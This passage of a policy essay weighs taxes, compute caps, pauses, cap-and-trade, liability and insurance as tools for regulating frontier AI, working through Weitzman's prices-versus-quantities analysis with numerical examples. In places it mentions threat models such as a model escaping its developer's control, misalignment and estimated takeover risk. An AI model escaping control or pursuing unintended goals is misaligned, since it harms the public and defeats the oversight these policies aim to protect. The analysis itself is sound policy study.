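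Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption first. If AI replaces much human labour, governments will lose wage tax revenue. If labour's share of national income fell from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, even a 100 per cent tax on wages could raise no more than 10 per cent of national income. A consumption tax at a constant rate would still reach people who live on profits or inherited wealth, and it would not discourage them from saving and investing. They would therefore allow a token tax at this stage, but only on final use by consumers.

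They would tax AI capital later, if autonomous AI systems came to produce most goods and kept a growing share of the output for their own expansion. A tax on human consumption would miss that share. Society would then have to decide how much of the growing stock of AI capital to take each year. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent. At that rate, a stock that grew by 10 per cent a year before tax would still grow by about 6 per cent after it.

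By this standard, Warren's and Wyden's taxes would come too early, because energy and data-centre services are mostly inputs that businesses use to produce something else. But Korinek and Lockwood consider only how to raise revenue. They expressly leave out taxes that would make developers pay for harm to others, including existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). So their advice to leave AI capital untaxed for now does not settle whether a government should tax dangerous training runs.

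### Collecting the tax

The choice of what to tax also determines what officials have to measure. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favour a token tax that sellers would add to the customer's bill. At a rate of 10 per cent, the tax on $1 of tokens would be 10 cents. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt business use.

Tokens are hard to count from outside, so a developer could report too few. The number in a text depends on its language and on the software that divides it up, and many models also produce hidden tokens while they work out an answer. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the developer's figure against its own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues concede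 that the first two methods still need research, so for now only the intrusive inspections would work.

A percentage tax on sales avoids some of this trouble, because invoices show what customers paid. But there is no invoice when a company runs a model on its own chips. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* adds that a token tax misses the training of new models. These gaps matter more for safety than for revenue, because a thief could steal a dangerous model, or the model could escape its developer's control, before the developer sells any tokens.

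A tax on compute would cover training, but the amount owed would fall whenever developers found more efficient methods. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer halves the operations needed for each token, the compute tax also halves, while a token tax stays the same. They conclude that tokens better reflect the human work that AI replaces.

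A company that pays a tax may pass some or all of the cost on to its customers, and economists call the way the cost is split the tax's incidence. If developers respond to a 2 per cent tax by raising prices by 1.5 per cent, their customers pay about three-quarters of it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that this can be useful when the harm grows with use, since customers buy less when prices rise. Catastrophic risk depends much more on what a model can do and how well its developer protects it, so lower use by customers barely reduces that risk.

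A tax on data centres also gives developers a reason to build them in another state or country, an effect called leakage. Republican senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that a taxed industry "goes elsewhere". A token tax based on the customer's location largely avoids the problem, because a developer that served Greek customers from a low-tax country would still owe Greek tax. Leakage reduces revenue, and it can also leave catastrophic risks in place. If our developer trained its model abroad to avoid a US tax, criminals could still use the model against American hospitals.

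Governments have long experience of collecting taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* counts this as an advantage of taxes over new safety rules, which need specialist auditors and tests that are still in development. The paper also reports that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Utilities already meter electricity, so this tax is fairly simple to collect. A tax on "AI companies" or "AI activity" would be harder to enforce, because companies could relabel their products or move part of their business into a separate firm.

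### The dispute over a compute tax

Many economists dislike taxing compute. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, starts from the standard result in tax theory that governments should avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods. A compute tax would raise the cost of drug research, weather forecasts and fraud detection, and shrink the economy before the government had any money to share out. Compute is also a form of capital, so if investors respond to the tax by building less, workers may bear much of the cost through lower wages.

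Albrecht also doubts that the tax would raise much. Spending on compute is small relative to the whole economy, so funding a large programme would require a very high rate. Doubling a tax's rate roughly quadruples the economic loss it causes. Legislators would have to decide whether a video game or a laptop uses taxable compute. Data centres could also move to Canada or the Gulf states.

The economist Simon Johnson favours a compute tax because he thinks it would slow automation, and Albrecht quotes him calling it a "sensible policy lever". Korinek and Lockwood agree with most of Albrecht's case for the present. They would exempt business use from a token tax, which addresses his objection to taxing inputs. Albrecht replies that a token tax with this exemption is an ordinary sales tax on AI services.

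The objections to taxing inputs and capital are strongest for taxes meant to raise money. The same theory recommends taxing activities that harm others, even when those activities are useful to business. Albrecht recognises this, but thinks compute may bring others more benefit than harm, for example by making later technology cheaper. In that case, the right policy would be a subsidy, although he doubts anyone knows enough to design a good one. He gives little attention to catastrophic risk and warns against policies based only on claims that AI is wonderful or deadly.

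The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much harm an extra unit of compute does. Even someone who thinks the danger is great has reason to hesitate over a uniform compute tax, because it would charge a weather forecaster and the developer of a dangerous model the same amount for the same number of operations.

### Limits on how developers use compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out ways for the US government to slow the development of more capable models. The group is mainly concerned about existential risk, especially once AI systems can do much of the research needed to build their successors. The paper mentions taxes and subsidies as other ways to influence developers but does not design any.

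| Option | What it limits | What an auditor must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All work to improve frontier models | That no compute goes to training or research |
| Compute floors, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Leaves 5% of compute for other research and training | How the developer divides its compute, and what it publishes |
| Nine-month lag | How advanced a model may be if it helps with AI research | Which models the developer uses for AI research, and when it finished training them |
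| Maximum risk, for example 1% a month | The assessed chance of an existential catastrophe | The developer's models, safeguards and plans, in enough detail to forecast the risk |

The pause is temporary and would need little preparation. One version would require developers to use all their compute to serve customers, so they could keep earning money from existing models.

The compute floors would allow some research to continue. A developer that can perform 10^27 operations a year would have to use 7 × 10^26 for customers and 2.5 × 10^26 for published safety research. The remaining 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold for a single frontier model, would have to cover all its other research and training. But because the floors are set as shares of a developer's compute, a developer that bought enough chips to perform 2 × 10^27 operations a year could train a model at that threshold every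 year.

Auditors would have to check that work for customers was not disguised research. For example, a developer might pay an outside company to generate training data with the developer's model and hand over the results. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It thinks whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce this, but would prefer to have auditors inside AI developers.

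The safety floor would require developers to publish their safety research because auditors would struggle to tell it from research that makes models more capable. A developer that used its safety compute to improve its models would have to publish the code and results, so its rivals would share the benefit of work it had paid for. Developers could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design. The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5 per cent and raise it only if the research proved useful for safety.

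Under the nine-month lag, a model that finished training in January could not help with AI research until October, although the developer could sell it to the public immediately. The lag would give people time to discover a model's faults before it helped to build the next one. It would slow progress little if AI sped up research only slightly, so people who doubt the danger might accept it. The AI Futures Project sees the lag as an alternative to the compute floors. Auditors enforcing the lag would have to decide what counts as AI research, which is difficult when the same model also writes the company's ordinary software.

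The group prefers the maximum-risk rule if the government can prepare for it. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each developer's risk for a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates. A developer could meet the limit by working more slowly or by using safer methods, whereas the other options would slow it down no matter how safe its methods were.

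The suggested figure of 1 per cent a month is very high. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 per cent. The AI Futures Project got this figure of 1 per cent by assuming that full-speed development would carry a 75 per cent risk of an AI takeover, and that regulation could lower this to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. These assumptions are the group's guesses, offered only as an example.

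Nobody has shown that assessors can estimate such risks reliably. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could misuse their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute is easier to check and leaves less room for favouritism, but it reflects danger less accurately, and most of the extra time it gained would come while models were still relatively weak.

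The risk limit would need the same estimate of expected harm as a Pigouvian tax. If assessors could produce a reliable estimate for our developer's model, the government could use it either to forbid the release or to set the tax.

Leakage affects limits as well as taxes. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. It expects US limits to slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. Limits in one country could gain about a year at most, so the group wants them to lead to an international agreement.

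### Cap-and-trade for AI

*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes a trading system like the ones several governments use for carbon emissions, but its main aims are to save energy and help universities and small companies compete. The government would give companies free allowances for the power they use to run models for customers. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years. Training would be exempt because, according to the paper, capping it would harm advanced research.

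Each company's allowance would be its output, in operations, multiplied by a benchmark for the power each operation should use. The government could adjust the result, for example to reward clean energy. A company that matched the benchmark would receive what it needs for its current output, and one that used half as much power per operation could sell half its allowance.

The paper shows mathematically why trading would reduce computing. It assumes that a company gains from each additional operation, but less than from the one before. Without trading, the company uses x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units of computing, where *a* is the cost of a unit and *k* describes how quickly the gains diminish. With trading, the company cannot sell the units it uses at the allowance price *b*, so it uses x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) instead. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company's use falls from 10 units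 to about 7.1.

This calculation takes each company's allowance as fixed. But under the paper's formula, a company that serves more customers would receive more allowances, so total computing could still grow unless the government tightened the benchmark fast enough. The scheme would therefore work more like an efficiency standard than a firm cap.

The paper also claims a safety benefit, since more competition would leave less power with the few companies most likely to build highly advanced AI. But its allowances would make it more expensive to serve customers without restraining training, which is the activity that worries the AI Futures Project. The compute floors would instead move computing from training to serving customers.

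Efficiency gains can also weaken a limit meant for safety. *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best American chips and found ways to approach the performance of leading models with much less computing. The paper presents this as a benefit because it saves energy. But if a government limited compute to hold back dangerous capabilities, similar efficiency gains would let developers reach those capabilities within the limit.

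## When a price works better than a limit

A tax on harm is cheaper than a uniform standard when companies face different costs of reducing harm. In the earlier example of two developers, a tax of $5 million per unit of expected harm achieved the same reduction for $6 million less. That result depends on the tax rate. As *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes, a tax set below the harm leaves part of it unpriced. At $2.5 million per unit, the first developer would remove only its two cheapest units and the second would remove none. Two units that would cost $3 million and $4 million to remove would remain, even though removing each is worth $5 million to the public.

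A government can also set a limit at the wrong level. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out when that mistake costs more than setting a price at the wrong level. Weitzman thought most economists vaguely preferred prices and most other people preferred direct limits, but that economic theory justified neither preference as a general rule. The choice matters only when the government is unsure of some cost or benefit. If it knew them all, it could get the same result either way. In the example, it could charge $5 million per unit, or order the first developer to remove three units and the second to remove one.

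### Weitzman's derivation

Suppose a government wants a developer to remove some units of expected harm. Marginal cost is what removing the last unit costs the developer, and marginal benefit is what removing it is worth to the public. Each further unit costs more to remove than the one before, so marginal cost rises by C″ per unit. Removing each further unit is also worth less, so the slope of marginal benefit, B″, is negative.

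The government knows both slopes but not the exact level of marginal cost. The true level differs from the government's estimate by a shock, *a*, which the developer discovers as it works. The shock is zero on average, and its variance, the average of a², is σ². The government must choose its instrument before anyone knows the shock.

1. With a limit, the government orders the amount at which expected marginal cost equals marginal benefit. The developer removes exactly that amount, whatever the shock.
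2. With a price, the government charges for each unit of harm that remains, at a rate equal to marginal cost and benefit at the same point. The developer removes units until its true marginal cost equals the rate. A shock of *a* therefore changes the amount it removes by −a/C″, so it does less when costs are unexpectedly high.
3. This change alters both the developer's cost and the public's benefit by the price times the number of units, and these two amounts cancel out. What remains is a saving in cost of a²/(2C″) and a change in benefit of B″a²/(2C″²), which is a loss because B″ is negative.
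4. Averaging over all possible shocks replaces a² with σ². The average advantage of the price over the limit is then

Δ = σ²/(2C″) + σ²B″/(2C″²) = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

The price is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the limit is better when marginal benefit is steeper.

Suppose marginal cost rises by $2 million with each unit removed (C″ = 2), and the shock is plus or minus $2 million with equal probability (σ² = 4). At the government's target, expected marginal cost and marginal benefit are both $10 million. If the government sets a price of $10 million per unit, the developer removes one unit less than the target when its costs are high and one unit more when they are low.

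| | Developer's cost | Public benefit if B″ = −1 | Public benefit if B″ = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High costs, one unit less | Saves $11 million | Loses $10.5 million | Loses $13 million |
| Low costs, one unit more | Spends $9 million | Gains $9.5 million | Gains $7 million |
| Average advantage of the price (Δ) | | +$0.5 million | −$2 million |

The developer reacts to the price in the same way whether marginal benefit is nearly flat or steep. The reaction is useful when marginal benefit is nearly flat, because it saves money and each unit is still worth about as much as expected. If marginal benefit is steep, losing a unit does a lot of harm and gaining one does little good, so the public would rather have a fixed amount.

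A price can go badly wrong when marginal cost rises slowly. By the same formula, if marginal cost rose by only $0.1 million per unit, a shock of $2 million would change the amount by 20 units. A developer that can rent any number of chips at the same price, and gains about the same from each, might react this strongly to a small error in a compute tax. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than limits can.

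### Several developers and shared surprises

The case for a price is stronger when there are more companies, provided their costs are unrelated to each other. Some companies will then do more than expected and others less, so the total will stay near the target.

For *n* similar companies, Weitzman's formula multiplies the benefit term by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between their costs. In the case with B″ = −6, the benefit term is −3 and the cost term is +1. If four developers with uncorrelated costs share the work, the benefit term shrinks to −0.75 and the price is better by 0.25. If their costs are perfectly correlated, the benefit term stays at −3 and the limit is better by 2. The limit is better whenever the correlation is above about 0.11.

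Frontier AI has few developers, and they use similar chips and methods. If one finds a safety problem unexpectedly expensive to solve, its rivals probably will too, which favours a limit over a price.

Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it normally makes both instruments worse by the same amount. But it does affect the choice between them if costs and harm rise together. A model with unexpected abilities may be both more dangerous and harder to make safe. A developer facing a price would then do less safety work just when the public needed more. When B″ = −1, the price's advantage of 0.5 disappears if the covariance between the cost and harm shocks (a measure of how far they move together) is 1.

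These results matter less if a government can revise its rules constantly, because it can then correct either instrument as soon as it sees an error. Legislatures take months or years to change a statute, so their mistakes last longer.

Weitzman also recognised that a government may be unable to measure the thing it wants to price. Inspectors can easily check whether an open-pit mine has installed the required equipment, but they cannot easily measure how much pollution seeps into the ground. Similarly, an AI auditor can check whether a developer ran certain tests or restricted access to a model, but cannot measure the expected harm that remains. This is a strong efficiency argument for standards of conduct, provided the required conduct reduces the harm.

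Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extended the analysis to several governments acting separately and found that each should still compare the slopes of its own marginal benefit and marginal cost. But he assumed that uncertainties were independent across jurisdictions, which is doubtful for California, New York and the EU because they regulate many of the same models from the same companies.

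### Caps where harm jumps

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, uses similar reasoning to choose between taxes and caps on computing. He is unsure whether slowing AI down is or ever will be desirable, but wants governments to know how to do it. He favours caps where harm jumps at some level of computing and taxes where it rises smoothly. He expects jumps from catastrophic misuse and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals people did not intend. He expects unemployment and other social harms to rise more gradually.

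Suppose a government knows that any training run above 10^27 FLOP will produce a model that can help terrorists design new diseases. It estimates that such a run is worth $300 million to a developer and tries to prevent it with a $400 million tax. If the run is actually worth $600 million, the developer will pay the tax and train the model, whereas a cap would stop it. A tax equal to the full expected harm might also stop the run, but the government would need to know how large the harm is to set that tax, while it can set a cap knowing only the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

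Calero's design for catastrophic risk has three parts:

- a cap on all the compute a company may use for research and development in a year;
- a progressive tax on research compute below that cap, with an exemption for small users;
- a separate cap on the compute in any single training run.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can use at most 10^27 operations (FLOP) a year, no matter how much it is willing to pay, and that a tax applies to operations above 5 × 10^26. The tax rate rises steadily from zero at that point to $1 per 10^18 operations at the cap. A company that used 8 × 10^26 operations would pay $90 million in tax, and its next 10^18 operations would cost an extra 60 cents.

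The cap covers research as a whole because most algorithmic progress comes from experiments rather than final training runs. But the effects of restricting research take time to appear, and a company could spend its whole yearly allowance on a single training run. The separate limit on training runs is meant to prevent this. It also makes cheating harder, because a large run is harder to disguise than many small experiments.

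Calero would let the caps rise over time, and would give a company a larger research allowance if regulators approved its safety case, a documented argument that it could manage faster progress safely. Three months of tests might allow the developer in our example to use more research compute. He would address unemployment with a tax instead of a cap, charged on the use of AI and rising with the system's abilities.

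As AI becomes more valuable, companies will be willing to pay more for research compute, so a fixed tax will slow them down less. A fixed cap will still restrain them, but they will have more to gain from breaking it.

### Does harm really jump, and where?

Calero accepts that equal amounts of compute do not cause equal harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a company emits it, but a computing operation used for frontier AI research may be much more dangerous than one used by a start-up. He therefore doubts that carbon-style permit trading would suit AI. If a cautious developer sold permits to a reckless one, total compute would stay the same while the danger rose. Williams gives this view some support in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities*, which finds that fixed limits may be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

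The same objection applies to Calero's own tax and cap. An experiment that makes a model better at hacking uses up the allowance no faster than one that makes it easier to control. The larger allowance for companies with approved safety cases would help, but only if regulators could judge those cases well.

Nobody knows how much compute will produce a dangerous ability. Suppose that a model above some unknown point has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, so that crossing the point creates $5 billion of expected harm. Suppose also that the point is equally likely to lie in any of ten steps of 10^26 FLOP. Each step then adds one-tenth of $5 billion, or $500 million, to the expected harm. The harm jumps at a single point, but because the government doesn't know where that point is, the expected harm rises in a straight line. Marginal expected harm is therefore constant, and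 in that case Weitzman's formula favours a price.

The government could tax each step at $500 million, and the developer would take a step only if it was worth more than the tax plus the cost of the computing. A cap in the middle of the range could turn out to be too high or too low. If the dangerous ability appeared after two steps, the cap would not prevent it, and the developer would have no reason to stop before reaching the cap. If the ability appeared after ten, the cap would have blocked several steps of harmless research.

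The case for a cap is stronger if people can discover the danger point as they approach it. Calero wants to limit the speed of progress so that tests can catch dangerous abilities as they emerge. His argument for a cap on research therefore depends on those tests, and on someone tightening the rules when a test finds a dangerous ability. If no one adjusts the cap, its benefit depends on how well it was first set. A cap may also help weaker companies catch up, because it restrains the leaders first, and companies might evade it by splitting into several legal entities.

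*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes the regulator knows even less. It finds that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a hard quota on experiments, can give the regulator the best result it can guarantee, however the developer learns about its technology. This resembles Calero's mixture, but the developer pays the tax once, as an entry fee, and owes nothing more for experiments up to the quota, whereas Calero's tax becomes steeper as the developer does more research.

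### Waiting to learn whether AI is dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a danger that people can discover only with time. In its model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the new technology's quality.

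In the numerical example, people start with a 20 per cent belief that a disaster will come. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate, which under the model's learning rule falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is therefore to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others follow as the estimate falls.

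Adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the possible damage grows faster too. Delay also sacrifices less, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

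These decades depend on the numbers Acemoglu and Lensman chose. They assume that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. They also assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. If early use taught people how to avoid harm, some faster experimentation might be better.

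Companies adopt too quickly in the model because they consider only the damage they would suffer themselves. A tax can correct this if it equals the expected damage to everyone else:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q/(ρ − g).

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the disaster's yearly arrival rate if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and Q is the technology's quality. The damage per unit of quality is δ for society and γ for the company, ρ is the discount rate, and g is the technology's growth rate. If a disaster would do damage equal to three times a sector's output, and the company would bear one-third of that damage, the starting numbers above imply that the tax should be about 71 per cent of output when the technology grows at 2.6 per cent and five times output when it grows at 3.8 per cent. No company would pay the higher tax, so it would have the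 same effect as a ban.

The right tax also differs between sectors. False political content might do great harm to a democracy while earning money for a social media company. A uniform tax cannot change the order in which companies adopt the technology, so that company would still adopt it before companies that feared losses of their own. Acemoglu and Lensman show that banning the most dangerous uses until people are more confident can improve on no regulation. Combining the ban with a tax works better still.

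This supports the kind of rule Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047, one based on where people use an AI model. It gives less support to compute thresholds. But the economic model covers the adoption of a finished technology, not its training. A ban on using an AI model in hospitals would not stop a thief from copying it or criminals from using it to attack those hospitals.

### When expensive compute makes AI safer

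Developers need compute for safety research as well as for building more capable models, so a compute tax raises the cost of both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how such a tax would affect safety. In the model, developers compete for a prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt them all.

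Performance is p = BXₚ^β, where *Xₚ* is the compute spent on it. Safety, measured as the odds against a disaster, is s = AXₛ^α/p^θ, where *Xₛ* is the compute spent on safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance, α and β describe how much extra compute helps each, and θ describes how much harder a more capable model is to make safe.

When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. If θ is 2, a developer that quadruples its spending on both performance and safety halves its odds of avoiding disaster. A 90 per cent chance of safety (odds of nine to one) would fall to about 82 per cent (4.5 to one). A higher compute price helps in this case because it keeps developers from building models that are too hard to control.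 If θ is 0.5, the same increase in spending raises the odds of safety by about 41 per cent, so a compute tax would make disaster more likely.

No one has measured θ for catastrophic risk. Jensen and colleagues mention one experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but this is weak evidence about whether developers could control much more capable systems. A government that imposed a compute tax for safety would therefore have to guess θ.

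Subsidies have mixed effects too. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger by making the race closer. Even subsidizing a more cautious developer can increase the danger if its rival takes less care in order to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of input values, so they are regular patterns, not mathematical proofs. The model also fixes the size of the prize and does not let developers leave the race. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing the price of compute alone is not especially promising. Taxes or subsidies that depend on passing a safety audit would probably work much better. Such a tax would need auditors,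 as a standard does, so it would lose one of the main administrative advantages of taxing compute.

### Liability as a price after the harm

Liability avoids the problem of estimating harm in advance, because a court sets the charge after the harm happens. But the charge affects a developer's decision only if the developer expects to pay it. The $60 billion developer in the earlier example had too little to lose to justify spending $50 million on tests. The tests would halve a one in 1,000 chance of losing the whole company, which would save more than $50 million on average only if the company were worth more than $100 billion. Even this assumes that victims could collect the company's full value after a disaster that had probably destroyed much of it.

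*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation is better: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether an injurer might be unable to pay, whether an injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

| Condition | How it applies to frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Developers know their own models best, which favours liability, but neither they nor officials can yet measure catastrophic risk reliably |
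| Ability to pay | The largest disasters could cost more than a developer owns, which favours regulation |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims of a cyberattack might never learn which model the attackers used, which favours regulation |
| Running costs | Courts act only after harm, which favours liability, but regulating a few large developers is also fairly cheap |

The chance of escaping a lawsuit makes the problem of limited assets worse. If victims could identify the right developer only half the time, the developer's expected loss would fall by half, and it would pay for the tests only if it were worth more than $200 billion.

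Shavell concludes that liability works well for ordinary accidents, but that society should regulate major hazards to health and the environment directly. A catastrophic AI accident resembles those hazards, while a chatbot giving one customer harmful financial advice is closer to an ordinary accident, because the customer knows whom to sue and the developer can pay.

Governments can combine liability with regulation. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* shows that this is generally better than using either alone, because regulators have imperfect information and injurers may escape paying for the harm they cause. Suppose officials cannot tell which of two developers has the more dangerous model, so they require one month of tests from both. Liability gives the more dangerous developer a reason to test for longer, while the requirement sets a minimum for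 a company too poor to pay damages. The state laws roughly follow this pattern, since they add duties and leave ordinary liability in place.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. Waiting helps when early predictions are poor, because officials might otherwise ban something harmless. But it helps less if the first reliable evidence is a disaster that the developer cannot pay for.

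### Making insurers set the price

Insurance could turn the uncertain cost of a future lawsuit into a bill that a developer pays now. Suppose the law required our developer to carry $200 billion of cover. For a one in 1,000 risk, the premium would be about $200 million before the insurer's expenses. If three months of tests halved the risk and the insurer halved the premium, the developer would save $100 million by spending $50 million. The developer would therefore run the tests, even though the company was worth only $60 billion.

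If the insurer charged the same premium with or without the tests, insurance would weaken the developer's incentive to be careful, because testing would save it nothing and the insurer would pay for any disaster. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do enough to outweigh moral hazard. They can charge riskier companies more, inspect them, leave them to bear part of the loss, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research.

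Trout thinks insurance could be very useful for frontier AI because developers have several reasons to spend too little on safety. They may be unable to pay for the damage from a disaster, and they are racing for customers. Their rivals benefit from any safety research they publish, and their founders may be too confident. Market pressure discourages a company from selling faulty products to its own customers, but does much less to protect strangers from a catastrophe.

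Trout prefers a narrow insurance requirement that covers the catastrophic risks of a few major developers and encourages them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Requiring every AI company to buy insurance would not be enough. Competing insurers might charge too little to win business, and some have encouraged their customers to comply superficially or hide information. Trout's proposed law would also forbid a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned.

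Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research. His proposal would still require an insurer to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. A mutual would have more reason to estimate it carefully than a company racing its competitors, because the mutual's members would share the cost. It would not necessarily have better data, though. Insurance would in practice combine a price with a standard, because developers would have to follow the insurer's safety rules to qualify for cheaper cover.

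### How far efficiency explains the use of standards

Legislators have good economic reasons not to rely on a flat compute tax. Compute is a poor measure of danger, and raising its price may even reduce safety. A tax also loses much of its usual advantage because there are only a few developers and their costs are similar. The limits of liability also justify rules that apply before a disaster. Officials can enforce many standards without measuring expected harm, but they would have to measure it to set an accurate tax.

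These arguments do not justify every standard. Weitzman compared a price with a fixed amount, but California's law sets neither, because developers choose their own commitments. If catastrophic harm rises steeply enough to favour a limit over a tax, it also favours a binding limit, such as the ban on unreasonably risky releases that California and New York dropped.

A better efficiency argument for disclosure is that incident reports and risk assessments could help officials learn which abilities are dangerous and which precautions work. That knowledge could help them set a limit or a tax later. Guerreiro and colleagues would also have the regulator use such information to decide whether a model can be released, a power the state laws do not give officials.

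Efficiency also doesn't explain why no legislature has combined an audit with a charge. Illinois will make large developers pay for yearly audits. It could charge a company less if an auditor found good safeguards, without pricing every unit of harm exactly. Auditors would have to judge the quality of the safeguards as well as the company's compliance, and companies would try harder to influence them when money depended on the result. Regulators would need to design the charge carefully for these reasons, but they would face the same difficulties with a strict standard.

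Economic theory explains fairly well why legislators rejected a uniform compute tax, but much less well why they chose standards that require so little of developers.

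## Who gains, who pays and what the voting rules allow

Two rules can reduce harm by the same amount and still divide the cost very differently. In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this to explain why governments so often limited pollution directly, although economists of differing political views recommended taxing it. They argued that polluting companies prefer a limit and have enough influence over politicians to get one.

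### How a limit can make companies richer

Buchanan and Tullock's argument starts with a competitive industry whose output harms outsiders. The companies can reduce the harm only by producing less. The government can tax each unit, or it can give each existing company a quota and keep newcomers out.

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units when the price is P dollars. Each unit costs $40 to make and does $20 of harm to outsiders. Competition holds the price at $40, so customers buy 60 units. Either a total quota of 40 units or a tax of $20 per unit would raise the price to $60.

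| | No rule | Quota of 40 units | Tax of $20 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 | $60 | $60 |
| Units sold | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Companies' profit | $0 | $800 | $0 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $0 | $800 |
| Harm to outsiders | $1,200 | $800 | $800 |

Customers lose $1,000 under either rule. They pay $800 more for the 40 units they still buy and lose $200 of benefit from the 20 units they give up. The two rules are equally efficient and differ only in who receives the $800.

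Under the quota, four equal companies would earn $200 each, so each could spend up to $200 lobbying for the quota instead of the tax. They would even prefer the quota to no rule, because it limits production as a cartel would. The treasury would forgo $800 in revenue, but each taxpayer's share is too small to justify campaigning against the quota.

The profit lasts only while newcomers stay out. If the government gave a fifth company its own quota of 10 units, the price would fall to $50 and each company's profit to $100. A sixth company would bring the price back to $40 and end the profit.

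A rule about conduct works differently from a quota. If the government required a safety test that cost every company $10 per unit, competition would set the price at $50 and no company would earn extra profit. But a company that could do the test for $2 would make $8 on each unit, as long as it could not serve the whole market by itself. A standard can therefore help a company that meets it at a lower cost than its rivals.

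A government may also choose a limit for good economic reasons. In a comment on Buchanan and Tullock's article, Yohe points out that work on regulation under uncertainty, including Weitzman's, had already cast doubt on economists' general preference for taxes.

### Lobbyists and legislators

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that the companies would get their way. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, also consider the legislators. They describe a political market in which companies, campaign groups and unions demand particular instruments, and legislators supply support for them. Supporting an instrument has drawbacks for a legislator, such as the time spent learning how it works or the anger of voters who dislike it. If these drawbacks are too great, an industry may not get an instrument it badly wants.

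Companies have a reason to prefer a standard to a tax even when the standard brings them no profit. A standard would make our developer pay for its tests, while a Pigouvian tax would also charge it for the expected harm that remained. Keohane and colleagues use this difference to explain why American industry opposed pollution taxes almost unanimously. Companies object to auctioned permits for the same reason, but not to permits that the government gives them free.

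Environmental groups often opposed taxes too. Some objected on principle to selling a "license to pollute", and others feared that politicians would cut the rate later. They also had a tactical reason, since a tax would have moved environmental policy from congressional committees that favoured strong protection to tax committees that were generally more conservative. Sponsors of AI safety rules could lose control in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, whereas a tax on compute would go to the Committee on Ways and Means.

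Standards appeal to legislators partly because many legislators are lawyers and know how to write rules of conduct. They can also write exemptions and special terms into standards to protect particular districts, while a tax leaves the market to decide who does how much of the work. Standards also keep regulatory agencies busy with tasks their staff already know how to do.

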